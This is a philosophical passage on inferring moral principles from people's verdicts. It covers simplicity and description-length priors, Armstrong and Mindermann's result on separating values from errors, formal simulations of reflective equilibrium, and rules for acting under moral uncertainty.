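We might prefer simple principles for two reasons. First, verdicts contain errors, and a complicated set of principles can fit those errors too. This concern fades as verdicts accumulate, and it applies even if we only want to describe how someone judges. Second, we might believe that the moral truth is itself simple. This reason keeps its force however many verdicts we collect, and it needs a separate defence.

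Statisticians know the problem of errors from curve fitting. If measurements scatter around a smooth curve, a curve with enough bends will pass through every point, but it will predict new measurements badly because it has followed the scatter. In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994), the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober reject the traditional view that data can't indicate what form a curve should take. They use a result that Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973, which estimates how accurately a family of curves will predict new data:

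estimated accuracy = ln *P*(data | best-fitting curve in the family) − *k*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. Choosing the parameters to suit the data makes the fit look better than it will be on new data. On average, and with enough data, the exaggeration is about one unit for each parameter, so Akaike subtracts *k*.

When a set of principles weighs considerations against each other, the weights are adjustable parameters. Suppose a version with two weights gives the verdicts a log probability of −33 and a version with five gives them −31. Subtracting one for each weight gives estimates of −35 and −36, so we should expect the version with two weights to predict slightly better. An extra weight is worth adding only if it makes the verdicts more than *e* times (about 2.7 times) as probable.

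This argument assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, and it depends entirely on random error in the judgments. It doesn't assume that morality is simple, or even that the person's own principles are. It gives no reason to prefer A to A\*, because they give identical verdicts and neither has a parameter that could be fitted to the errors.

### Counting bits

*Minimum description length*, a method that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, extends the idea to principles written in words. We can send a person's verdicts to a recipient who already has the case descriptions by sending a set of principles and then listing the verdicts it gets wrong. The method selects the set that makes the whole message shortest.

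Suppose we have 100 verdicts and two principle sets, a short one with ten exceptions and a long one with three. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten cases out of 100, so saying which ten are exceptions takes log₂ of that number, or 44.0 bits. Choosing three takes 17.3 bits. (We also have to say how many exceptions there are, but this costs 6.7 bits for either set, so it doesn't affect the comparison.)

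| | Short set | Long set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stating the principles | 30 bits | 80 bits |
| Listing the exceptions | 44.0 bits | 17.3 bits |
| Total | 74.0 bits | 97.3 bits |
| Total in a vocabulary that states the long set in 50 bits | 74.0 bits | 67.3 bits |

In the original vocabulary, the short set has the lower total despite fitting the verdicts less well. With 200 verdicts and the same error rates, the long set would have the lower total, at 116.3 bits to the short set's 120.4, because we count the principles only once while the list of exceptions keeps growing.

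The last row shows that a change of vocabulary can also reverse the result. Suppose the long set refers three times to what a person would accept on reflection, at 15 bits each time. Replacing each reference with a single new 5-bit word shortens the long set from 80 bits to 50. The short set stays the same length because it never mentions the idea, and both sets still give the same verdict on every case as they did before.

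Choosing a vocabulary amounts to choosing a prior. We can turn lengths into probabilities by giving a set that takes *L* bits a prior proportional to 2^(−*L*). A code can shorten some descriptions only by lengthening others, just as raising one probability means lowering another. The new word saves 30 bits, so it makes the long set about a billion times more probable relative to the short one before we consider any verdicts. As Goodman's "grue" showed, we can't defend a vocabulary just by saying that its words seem basic to us.

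We could measure the length with a language model, by taking −log₂ of the probability it assigns to the text of each set. This saves us from designing a code by hand, but the model will give shorter codes to familiar moral claims, so its default values become part of the prior.

### What the invariance theorem repairs

One might hope to escape the problem by using the most general measure of simplicity, *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity of an object in a programming language is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The *invariance theorem* concerns any two languages *L* and *M* that can each run every possible program. There is a constant *c* such that, for every object *x*,

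|*K*_L(*x*) − *K*_M(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

This is because we can write an interpreter for *M* in *L*. Any program in *M* then works in *L* if we put the interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter adds the same number of bits to every program.

So if one principle set fits better than another by a constant margin per verdict, the choice of language stops mattering once there are enough verdicts. If the short set has an error rate of 10% and the long set 3%, the long set saves about 0.27 bits per verdict. If *c* is 200 bits, a change of language can shift the comparison by at most 400 bits, which about 1,500 verdicts would offset.

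The theorem doesn't help with 100 verdicts, though, because a difference of 23 bits decided the example. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that *c* can be arbitrarily large and that nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. If two sets of principles fit equally well, more verdicts won't favor either one, so the choice of language can decide between them however many we collect. We also can't just calculate the right answer, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

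### Does morality have to be simple?

Monists think all moral verdicts come from a single basic principle. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that morality needs either one fundamental principle or a definite order of precedence among several, since otherwise nothing settles conflicts between them. Monists also object that a list of separate duties doesn't explain why those duties are on it.

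W. D. Ross was the best-known pluralist. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he listed duties to keep promises, make amends, return favours, distribute goods justly, help others, improve oneself and avoid harming people. He held that it matters more for a moral theory to fit the facts than to be simple, and saw no reason why every duty should have the same source. A pluralist can answer the complaint that nothing deeper explains the list by replying that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that the monist can't derive her one principle from another either.

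Ross's list of duties isn't a complete set of principles. He gave no general ranking of the duties and thought we have to judge each conflict as it comes. The list looks simple partly because it leaves out rules for weighing the duties against each other.

Is there any reason to think that the truth is on the monists' side? Simple theories in physics have often made successful predictions, which gives physicists some reason to expect that more of them will. Ethics has no comparable record, because we test moral theories mainly against verdicts, and the people who give those verdicts may already have a taste for simple principles. If morality consists of rules that a community has to teach and remember, its rules should be fairly simple. That still wouldn't show that whatever justifies them is simple. Without some account of what makes moral claims true, it seems unwise to overrule a verdict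 that a person still holds after careful thought just because doing so would shorten her principles. (Formal models of this process have to decide how much weight to give to systematicity.)

Particularists doubt that morality needs principles at all. Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and not in another. If I have borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if I learn that you stole it from the library. We could add "unless the lender stole it" to a principle about returning borrowed things, but Dancy sees no guarantee that such additions will end.

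Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply that right acts must have some pattern in common, otherwise nobody could learn to use the word "right" from a limited number of examples. Particularists can accept that people learn to recognise right acts while denying that anyone can write down what they have learned. A neural network can likewise learn to recognise faces without containing any short definition of a face.

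We can use description length to test part of this dispute. If half of the 100 verdicts are "permitted" and half "forbidden", listing them without any principles takes about 100 bits. Including the number of exceptions, the short set takes 81 bits and the long set takes 104 in the original vocabulary. So the short set captures a pattern in the verdicts, while the long set is no improvement on a plain list. If no set of principles ever took fewer bits than the list, even with thousands of verdicts, that would support particularism, though we might have used the wrong vocabulary or a poor extractor. If a set takes far fewer bits than the list, the person's verdicts follow a pattern, but a particularist can still deny that the pattern is what makes acts right.

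### Separating values from errors

So far we have treated exceptions as errors. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether simplicity could also tell us which parts of a person's behaviour are errors and which reflect her values. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand, but her opponent, Bob, has been betting confidently. She matches his bet, which ends the hand. Perhaps she wants money and judges from the cards that her hand is probably better. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and judges from his confidence that his hand is better. The two goals are opposites, but both explain what she did.

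In general, they describe a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. If nothing limits what the planner can be, any reward function fits any behaviour, since some planner would produce that behaviour whatever the reward function was. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that we know what she would do in every situation.

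We might hope that the simplest combination of planner and reward function would be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that several absurd combinations are always nearly as simple as the simplest one:

| What the person values | How she acts on it |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (every reward is 0) | She does what she does, whatever the rewards. |
| Doing exactly what she does (reward 1) | She maximises the immediate reward. |
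| Not doing what she does (reward −1 for doing it) | She minimises the immediate reward. |

The proof starts with the simplest combination that fits. Applying its planner to its reward function gives the person's behaviour, and constructing each row of the table from that behaviour takes only a few more instructions. If those instructions take at most *c* bits, each absurd combination is at most *c* bits longer than the simplest one.

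A similar argument applies to opposite values. If *p* and *R* fit, so do −*R* and a planner that treats every reward function as its negative, because the two reversals cancel. The lengths of these two combinations also differ by at most *c* bits.

The same thing happens with the 100 verdicts. Suppose we reverse everything the short principle set implies. The reversed set has 90 exceptions, but listing them still takes 44.0 bits, because saying which 90 verdicts are exceptions is the same as saying which ten are not. The message grows only by the few bits needed for "reverse". We reject this description because we assume that people's moral verdicts are right more often than wrong, which we can't establish from the verdicts themselves.

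The theorem depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the correct combination is the single symbol "0" and every other combination is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring *c* to be low, but how low is a matter of judgment, and even ten bits correspond to prior odds of about 1,000 to one. The theorem also doesn't imply that the correct combination is the shorter one, and there may be no gap in length if the language expresses "maximise" and "minimise" equally briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't solve the problem.

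They also conjecture that the combination we would consider reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a realistic planner must contain a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple account of human rationality without success.

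One objection is that these arguments would also count against using simplicity in physics. The laws of physics are complicated and physicists haven't finished finding them, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless there. A realistic planner and reward function could be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate human behaviour. This objection to the conjecture seems right, because the conjecture compares the reasonable combination with the absurd ones, while the evidence for it is mostly about the reasonable one alone. The objection doesn't affect the proof about opposite values.

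The comparison with physics also has a limit. Any combination that reproduces a person's behaviour is good enough for predicting it. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a follow-up essay, distinguishes prediction from modelling people to find out what they want so as to satisfy them. Attributing the opposite goal to Alice would be a disaster for that second purpose, even though it predicts the same bet.

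Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share some of these, because they often agree about who is making a mistake. Looking at how Alice reached her decision could also help, for example by showing whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's confidence. The nearest equivalent for moral verdicts is to ask people for their reasons, though trusting their answers also requires an assumption.

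### Simplicity built into extraction

People who use a language model to extract principles may never decide how much simplicity they want, because the settings decide for them. These are the relevant settings in the algorithm that Findeis and colleagues use:

| Setting | What it favours | What it can exclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum number of principles | Few principles | A pluralist's longer list |
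| Ten words per principle | Short statements | Exceptions and conditions |
| One principle from each cluster | Few kinds of consideration | A principle that differs from a similar one by an "unless" |
| Relevance to at least 10% of the verdicts | Scope | Considerations that are rare but decisive |

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a few principles can't capture everything about how people decide, and they suggest using an ordinary trained model when accuracy matters most. But someone who sees only the finished list can't tell that a different limit on its length might have produced a different moral theory.

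These limits are cruder than minimum description length, which favors a complicated set if it explains enough verdicts. With a maximum of five principles, no number of verdicts can justify a sixth. The 10% threshold has a similar defect, as we saw with the principle about saving lives. If such a principle is relevant to only eight of the 100 verdicts but reduces the short set's exceptions from ten to two, it saves 31.7 bits, so minimum description length would keep it if stating it took fewer bits than that.

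Removing repetition also affects the results. When Findeis and colleagues skipped the steps that remove near-duplicate principles, results improved on two of their four test datasets and got worse on the other two. They suspect that repeating a principle helps when the language model is strongly biased against it.

With very few verdicts, a strict limit is reasonable, but the result still depends heavily on the prior. Findeis and colleagues extracted three principles for each of two users of a chatbot comparison site, using 9 verdicts from one and 12 from the other. Nine two-way verdicts can distinguish at most 512 possibilities, too few to single out one word from a list of a thousand. The verdicts can rule out many principles, but most of the detail in the principles' wording has to come from the texts the user compared and from the extractor.

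We can test whether a limit on the number of principles matters by varying it and measuring fit on held-out verdicts. If fit keeps rising as we allow 5, 10 and then 20 principles, the lower limits are excluding useful principles. If fit levels off at five, more principles don't help predict this person's verdicts on similar cases, though a rare consideration could still matter in other cases.

The extractor may also prefer simplicity without being instructed to. Martin Carrier suggests studying such preferences in scientists by looking at cases where the evidence supports two theories equally, because their choice then shows what else they care about. He compares these cases to a solar eclipse, which lets us see the stars near the sun. Baumann proposes to study moral philosophers in the same way, and the method would also work on an extractor. We could write 100 pairs of principle sets, where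 both sets in a pair fit the same verdicts equally well and have about the same number of words, but one has three principles and the other has seven. We would then ask the extractor to choose between them, varying which set comes first. If it chose the set of three in 90 of the 100 pairs, we could learn little about the people whose verdicts it was given from the small number of principles in its own extractions.

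## Revising the verdicts as well as the principles

So far, verdicts have stayed fixed, and a set of principles lost fit when it conflicted with one. In reflective equilibrium, a person may give up the verdict instead. She looks for principles that account for her judgments, reconsiders the judgments that don't match, and repeats this until her principles and judgments agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers use this method even more often than they endorse it.

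Letting a person revise verdicts doesn't by itself narrow the choice of principles. "Never lie or break a promise" matches only two of the four original verdicts, but it matches all four once the person reverses the two about saving lives. Any consistent principles can be made to fit perfectly in this way, so something has to limit the revisions.

### A score for combinations of verdicts and principles

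Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a procedure that a computer can run. They represent a topic by a pool of sentences and their negations, along with valid arguments that connect them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts, which can be verdicts or general claims. Her *theory* is a consistent set of sentences from the same pool, which serve as her principles. The score of a combination is

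Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F,

where the three weights add up to one. If there are *n* sentences, not counting negations, the terms are:

| Term | Formula | What lowers it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account (A) | 1 − (*a*/*n*)² | *a* goes up by 1 for each commitment the theory contradicts or doesn't imply, and by 0.3 for each implication she hasn't accepted |
| Systematicity (S) | 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*q*)² | having many principles (*p*) compared with the number of sentences they imply, themselves included (*q*) |
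| Faithfulness (F) | 1 − (*f*/*n*)² | *f* goes up by 1 for each starting commitment she drops or reverses |

Faithfulness keeps her from changing the subject, and it gives her starting commitments some credit. New commitments don't lower it.

The procedure first finds the theory with the highest score for her current commitments, then the commitments with the highest score for that theory. It repeats these two steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change. The result is a *full equilibrium* if no other combination of theory and commitments scores higher and she accepts exactly what her theory implies.

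### Giving up a trolley verdict

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences based on a 2008 article by Judith Jarvis Thomson:

1. A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages.
2. A bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five.
3. A bystander must not push a man in front of a trolley to save five workers.
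4. You must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

Someone starts with the first three, which are verdicts. The fourth is a principle that implies the first and third but contradicts the second. Freivogel sets the weights at 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

With the principle as her theory, *a* is 1.3, because the theory contradicts one verdict and she hasn't yet accepted the principle itself. That gives a score of 0.942. Using her three verdicts as the theory would score only 0.909, since three principles are less systematic than one. So the procedure chooses the principle and then revises her commitments to match it. She accepts the principle and reverses her verdict on diverting the trolley, which lowers faithfulness to 0.9375 but raises account to 1. The score rises to 0.994, and no further change improves it. (Thomson, who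 had earlier defended the verdict, gave it up in the same article.)

With other weights, the verdict survives. The last column uses another weighting that Freivogel tested, with 0.46 for account, 0.10 for systematicity and 0.44 for faithfulness:

| Where she could end up | Score with 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | Score with 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts the principle and reverses the verdict on diverting | 0.9938 | 0.9725 |
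| Accepts the principle but keeps the verdict it contradicts | 0.9656 | 0.9713 |
| Rejects the principle and uses her three verdicts as the theory | 0.9125 | 0.9750 |

Reversing the verdict lowers her score by 0.0625 × αF, and doing without the principle lowers it by 0.25 × αS. She therefore does better to keep all three verdicts than to reverse one if faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity, and this comparison uses no facts about trolleys.

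### Do different people reach the same equilibrium?

Freivogel then ran the model on 13,000 randomly generated argument structures, each with seven sentences and five to eight arguments. The sentences had no content, so the results concern the procedure and not any particular moral question. For each structure he drew two random sets of starting commitments, as if two people were thinking about the same topic. He counted only full equilibria, because a defender of the method could blame a bad result short of full equilibrium on an unfinished process.

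| Result | Number or share |
| --- | --- |
| Starting points that led to at least one full equilibrium | 13,621 of 26,000 (52%) |
| Of these, starting points that led to more than one | 3,181 (23%) |
| Pairs that reached the same equilibrium, where each person had only one | 648 of 2,444 (27%) |
| Pairs with compatible commitments | 7% before, 31% after |
| Average similarity within pairs | 0.46 before, 0.57 after |

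Two people's commitments are compatible if one person could hold all of them without contradiction. Similarity runs from 0 to 1. A sentence on which the two people contradict each other reduces it twice as much as a sentence on which only one of them takes a position. In the trolley example, the person's starting and final commitments have a similarity of 0.625.

The outcomes often differ, but agreement does increase. The rise in compatibility probably overstates how far people move towards each other, because part of it comes from people removing their own contradictions. A pair counts as incompatible if either person's starting commitments are inconsistent on their own, as random ones often are, whereas nobody in full equilibrium has inconsistent commitments. Of the pairs that started out compatible, 17% ended up incompatible, because any theory that accounted for both people's commitments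 was so unsystematic that each person chose a more systematic one, and their choices conflicted.

Freivogel ran the model from every possible starting point in 30 structures to find out which positions people can reach. A person can accept, reject or ignore each of seven sentences, which gives 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 starting points, excluding the one where they ignore all seven. In a typical structure, 870 of these led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria among them. This counts against critics who suspect that there are as many equilibria as starting points. But in all 30 structures, every sentence was part of some equilibrium and its negation was part of another, so a person could end up accepting or rejecting any of the seven sentences, depending on their starting commitments.

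### Ties and starting points

One starting point can lead to two equilibria only if, at some step, two theories or two sets of commitments have the same score and the model picks one at random. Beisbart and colleagues give an example with five commitments. One principle implies the first three and contradicts the fourth, while another implies the last three and contradicts the second. The procedure might begin with the second principle and keep the first commitment as an extra principle. It then drops the extra principle to make the theory more systematic, and drops the commitment too, because no principle accounts for it any longer. If the random choice had gone the other way, the person would have kept the first commitment and given up the fifth.

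A, B and C are tied in the same way. Each is a single principle that implies all four original verdicts, so a person can adopt any of them and accept everything it implies without giving up a verdict. Account, systematicity and faithfulness then all equal 1, so the score is 1 whatever the weights. Being allowed to revise verdicts doesn't help the person choose, because none of the three principles requires a revision.

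The other source of plurality is that people start from different commitments, and faithfulness requires each of them to stay close to their own. Even a single person may settle on different principles depending on which cases an interviewer asks her about, because her starting commitments depend on those cases.

Freivogel's results for five weightings show how much each source contributes:

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Starting points with more than one equilibrium | Pairs that reached the same one | Different equilibria per structure (median) |
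| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 17% | 34% | 16 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 23% | 27% | 22 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 22% | 31% | 32 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 21% | 24% | 33 |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 22% | 15% | 55 |

Ties are about as common under every weighting. The number of equilibria varies much more, falling from 55 to 16 as the weight on systematicity rises from 0.10 to 0.55. Freivogel suggests that the model increases agreement because systematicity leaves people fewer theories to choose from. If he is right, the agreement comes largely from a preference for systematic theories that he gave to everyone in the model. Both people in a pair also have the same weights and accept the same arguments, which real people often don't.

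### Who sets the weights?

Richard Brandt complained in 1985 that reflective equilibrium seems to be just "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Beisbart and colleagues reply that whether this is so depends on the weight given to faithfulness. They leave open whether the method itself requires particular weights, whether the weights should vary with the topic, or whether each person may choose her own. If each person chooses, the method covers more of the ways people actually change their minds but gives them less guidance. Freivogel picked his main weighting because it was good at producing full equilibria. That is a sensible way to set up a simulation, but it doesn't show that anyone ought to reason with those weights.

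The exact formulas also matter. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compared the original model with three variants. According to the report's introduction, Beisbart and colleagues gave no reason for squaring the penalties, so two of the variants leave them unsquared. Two of the three let the person change her mind about only one sentence at a time, which is more realistic than searching through every possible theory. The simulations covered 576,000 combinations of variant, argument structure, starting commitments and weights.

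No variant was best overall, and performance was often highly sensitive to the weights, according to the report's *Summary*. Full equilibria were fairly rare on average. An appendix, *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, proves that the unsquared variants also have a sharp boundary. If account has more weight than faithfulness, every highest-scoring combination is a full equilibrium. If faithfulness has more weight, every highest-scoring combination keeps all of the person's starting commitments, even when they contradict each other.

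Squaring the penalties can also change the result in the trolley example. With squaring, keeping all three verdicts beats reversing one only if faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity, but without squaring, more than twice the weight is enough. With weights of 0.60 for account, 0.10 for systematicity and 0.30 for faithfulness, the highest-scoring combination reverses the verdict on diverting if we square the penalties and keeps it if we don't.

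Freivogel and Cacean also point out that the measure of systematicity is flawed because it gives any theory with one principle the maximum score, however little the principle implies. If someone's entire theory is "a bystander may divert the trolley" and she drops her verdicts on the judge and the bridge, the result scores 0.975 with the original weights, compared with 0.9125 for keeping all three verdicts. Freivogel and Cacean discuss several replacements for the measure, but none meets all six of their criteria.

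All these simulations use at most nine sentences and their negations. A philosopher's reconstruction of Thomson's article needs 25 sentences, which allows about 850 billion sets of commitments. We don't know whether larger topics would have proportionally more or fewer equilibria, though Freivogel expects more ties.

### Agreement through discussion

The people in Freivogel's model never talk to each other. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter used a different model and found that communities rarely settle on a small number of equilibria, even though every member reaches one. In later work, which Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) summarise, Baumgaertner and Lassiter let people see how others had judged a case. People used these precedents especially to break ties between their principle and their own first reaction. The more they communicated, the more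 likely they were to converge on the same principle.

Letting people revise their verdicts makes consensus look more achievable, but it doesn't show that their original verdicts supported the shared principle. If a group breaks ties by following whoever judged first, a different first judge might have led it to a different principle. Using a language model to extract principles could have the same effect. If many people are shown the model's principles and invited to revise the verdicts that don't fit, they may come to agree because they all received the same suggestion. Comparing the revised verdicts with the original ones would show how much of the fit came from the revisions.

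Folke Tersman proposes that you shouldn't count a verdict as a considered judgment, or use it as a starting point, if someone as well placed to judge as you are disagrees with it. This makes people less likely to reach radically different equilibria. But as Tersman accepts, it also leaves fewer verdicts to work from, so more theories will fit them equally well.

### Is the method too weak?

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that reflective equilibrium is too weak to justify what people believe. They granted for the sake of argument that each person would reach a single equilibrium, but denied that people with different starting points would reach the same one. If the method can justify one person in believing that the bystander may divert the trolley and another in believing that he may not, we seem to learn little from it about who is right.

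Freivogel gives a pluralist reply, accepting that several positions can be equally justified. He proposes reporting every equilibrium together with the starting commitments, arguments and weights that produced it. A single starting point can almost never be used to justify just anything, since only 8 of 30,879 starting points led to a group of equilibria that together included every sentence and its negation. He adds that people who discover they disagree drastically have a reason to reconsider, so their equilibria may not last.

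The reply works best when people start with different evidence. Two detectives with different clues can justifiably suspect different people, although at most one of them is right. But starting commitments are like clues only if they have some credibility of their own, and the random ones in the simulations have none. The model doesn't represent credibility, so it can't show how many of the 22 equilibria would remain if people had to start from verdicts they had good reason to trust. Until someone shows that, Kelly and McGrath's objection still has force against the claim that the method leads to moral truth, though much less against using the method to work out what a particular person thinks.

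Ties are harder for a pluralist to explain. When one starting point leads to two equilibria, a person starts with the same commitments, arguments and weights whichever one she reaches, and only a random choice determines which it is. She can't defend her principle by citing anything that someone in the other equilibrium lacks. If she knows about the tie, it seems more reasonable for her to accept what the two equilibria have in common and suspend judgment about the rest.

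## Acting and reporting when several principle sets remain

Someone who suspends judgment between rival principles may still have to act, and so may an AI system that works from extracted principles. Suppose A, B and C all remain, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and we have to decide whether to lie to a would-be killer to protect a patient. A and B permit the lie, and C forbids it. Suppose also that we can quantify how much better or worse the lie is than staying silent. Its value is +1 under A and B, but −10 under C, which classes deceiving someone who would object as a grave wrong.

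### Five rules

*Regret* is how much worse an option is than the best one available, according to a given principle set. Lying has a regret of 10 if C is right, and silence has a regret of 1 if A or B is right.

| Rule | What it requires | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow any verdict that all sets share and refer other cases to people | Verdicts, and someone to ask | Refer |
| Take a weighted vote | Verdicts and probabilities | Lie, by 0.8 to 0.2 |
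| Maximise expected value | Probabilities, and values on a shared scale | Stay silent, since 0.5 + 0.3 − 2 = −1.2 |
| Minimise the worst regret | Values on a shared scale | Stay silent, since 1 is less than 10 |
| Pick one set by an openly stated criterion | A criterion | Lie, if the criterion is the highest probability |

Referring disputed cases to people requires the weakest assumptions, but the number of referrals can only rise as we find more rival principle sets. It also doesn't help when there is no time to ask, because waiting is then itself a choice.

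Picking the most probable set has a less obvious flaw. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call it the problem of theory individuation in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Suppose we notice that A covers two versions that measure harm slightly differently, each with probability 0.25. B is now the most probable set, so the verdict on the lie to the stranger changes from permitted to forbidden, though we have learned nothing about the case. A weighted vote avoids this, since the two versions of A still have 0.5 between them. But if we give every extracted list one vote, five rewordings of A will outvote B and C.

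A vote doesn't take into account how much is at stake. MacAskill and his co-authors give the example of Susan, who thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare matters a great deal and that it doesn't matter at all. Two of her three options are permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. The third is slightly wrong on both, but seems the sensible choice. Maximising expected value can select it, but a vote never would, and neither would a rule of following unanimous verdicts, since both views forbid it.

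MacAskill and colleagues defend expected value by comparing moral uncertainty with uncertainty about other things. One objection is that moral truths, unlike the weather, couldn't have been otherwise, so it makes no sense to speak of their chances. They reply that the thousandth digit of π couldn't have been otherwise either, but if we haven't worked it out, we should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is 7. The comparison is even closer if we only want to know which principles a particular person follows, because that is an ordinary fact about her.

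When several sets of principles fit the verdicts equally well, the probabilities we assign them come from our priors, so we should publish those priors with any vote or expected value that uses them.

Using a further criterion to pick one set makes most sense if we want what the criterion requires anyway. Rudin and colleagues recommend searching all the good models for one that also meets a requirement such as fairness or monotonicity (raising a given input never lowers the prediction). A moral equivalent of monotonicity would be that saving more lives never turns a permitted act into a forbidden one. It is best to state the criterion before looking at what the rival sets imply, so that we can't choose it to select our favourite.

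### When values share no scale

The −10 in the example is hard to justify. C only permits or forbids acts, so its verdicts would be the same if we divided all its values by 20. C's value for the lie would then be −0.5. The lie's expected value would be +0.7 and its worst regret 0.5, so both rules would recommend lying.

Theories that do measure value have the same problem. Prioritarianism differs from utilitarianism in giving extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. MacAskill and colleagues show that we can't compare the two by assuming that saving a life matters equally on both. In their example, a drug gives someone nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. For someone aged 16, the drug is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian. For someone aged 64, it is worth 9 and about 0.54. One prioritarian unit would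 therefore equal 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second.

Some philosophers conclude that we can never or almost never compare values across theories. MacAskill and his co-authors reply that some comparisons are obvious. If two utilitarians disagree only about whether animals count, a human life is surely worth the same to both. Similarly, we can put two versions of A on the same scale if they differ only in whether lost trust counts as a harm.

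For theories with no such common ground, MacAskill and his co-authors want a method that gives each theory "equal say" in proportion to its probability. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst options as equal for every theory. Andrew Sepielli objected that this is arbitrary, since we could equally well match the gap between the best option and the average one. MacAskill and his co-authors prefer to match the variance, which measures how far a theory's values spread around their average, and argue that only this gives theories equal say.

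In a single choice between two options, matching either the range or the variance gives the same answer as a weighted vote. Over many choices, matching the variance lets a set count for more in choices where its stakes are unusually high. Suppose we consider 100 possible acts and each set's values average zero. A and B value every act at +1 or −1. If C gives values of ±10 to two acts and ±1 to the rest, its standard deviation is 1.73. Dividing by this changes C's value for the lie from −10 to −5.8, which gives the lie an expected value of −0.4. If C instead gives values of ±10 to 20 acts, the −10 becomes −2.2 and the expected value is +0.4. Whether to lie therefore depends on which other acts we include.

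These methods are for theories we can't otherwise compare, and they would give the wrong result for the two utilitarians. If a world of 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 to one and 500 to the other, matching the ranges makes the 100 humans worth 100 to the first but only 20 to the second. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) sensibly suggests that AI systems first combine comparable theories by expected value, then treat the result as a single theory alongside those it can't be compared with. For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and his co-authors use the Borda rule, which scores each option by its place in each ranking.

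### Small probabilities and enormous stakes

Even on a shared scale, an improbable theory can determine an act's expected value. In another of their examples, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure that he should, but gives 1% credence to a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so the expected value of lying is minus infinity. They reply that tiny chances of infinite rewards raise the same difficulty in ordinary decisions, where nobody has a fully satisfactory solution either. This shows that the difficulty isn't unique to moral uncertainty, but it leaves Doug's choice unresolved.

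*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) studies alternatives to maximizing expected value. In its example, a firefighting robot can enter one of two rooms. Under utilitarianism (99% probability), the left room has a value of −1 and the right −2. Under a duty-based theory (1% probability), the values are −10,000 and −1,000. The expected values are therefore −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so a robot that maximizes expected value enters the right room, even though the theory with 99% probability favors the left.

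They call a rule fanatical if, whatever theories we start with, we could add others that have a very low total probability but alone decide how the rule ranks the options. They prove that maximising expected value is fanatical however low that probability is. Choosing the option with the best worst-case value is also fanatical. That rule ignores probabilities altogether, as does minimising the worst regret.

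One alternative is a trimmed mean, which drops the lowest and highest values of each option up to a chosen share of the probability. Extreme values from a group of theories can't dominate this mean if the group's total probability is no more than that share. They can't dominate the weighted median if the group's total probability is below one half. In our example, the median favours the lie. So does trimming 20%, which removes C's value of −10, but trimming 10% removes nothing and leaves the mean at −1.2.

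This protection has a serious drawback. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that if one theory has a probability above one half, the others have no effect on the median, however much is at stake. A probability of 0.2 is also too high to dismiss. Most people would refuse a medicine with a one-in-five chance of serious harm and only a slight benefit. Trimming seems more reasonable for theories with a probability of 0.01 than for C.

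### Reconciling models that disagree

We might instead try to make the rivals agree. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, do this for equally good prediction models. Their most effective method, pairwise reconciliation, uses cases that have known answers but weren't used for training:

1. Find the two models whose predicted probabilities differ most.
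2. Collect the cases on which one model's prediction is clearly higher than the other's.
3. Find out which model does worse on those cases.
4. Shift its predictions towards the known answers and the average of all the models, and keep the change only if it reduces the error.
5. Make the same shift on new cases where the two models disagree in the same direction, then repeat the process with other pairs.

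They tested this on four datasets about income, reoffending, mobility and travel time, using 25 models for each and averaging over ten random seeds. The share of cases on which two models' probabilities differed by more than 0.05 fell by 91% to almost 100%. Accuracy changed by between −0.7% and +2.6%. The method guarantees that each accepted change reduces error on the cases with known answers, but the results on new cases are experimental findings.

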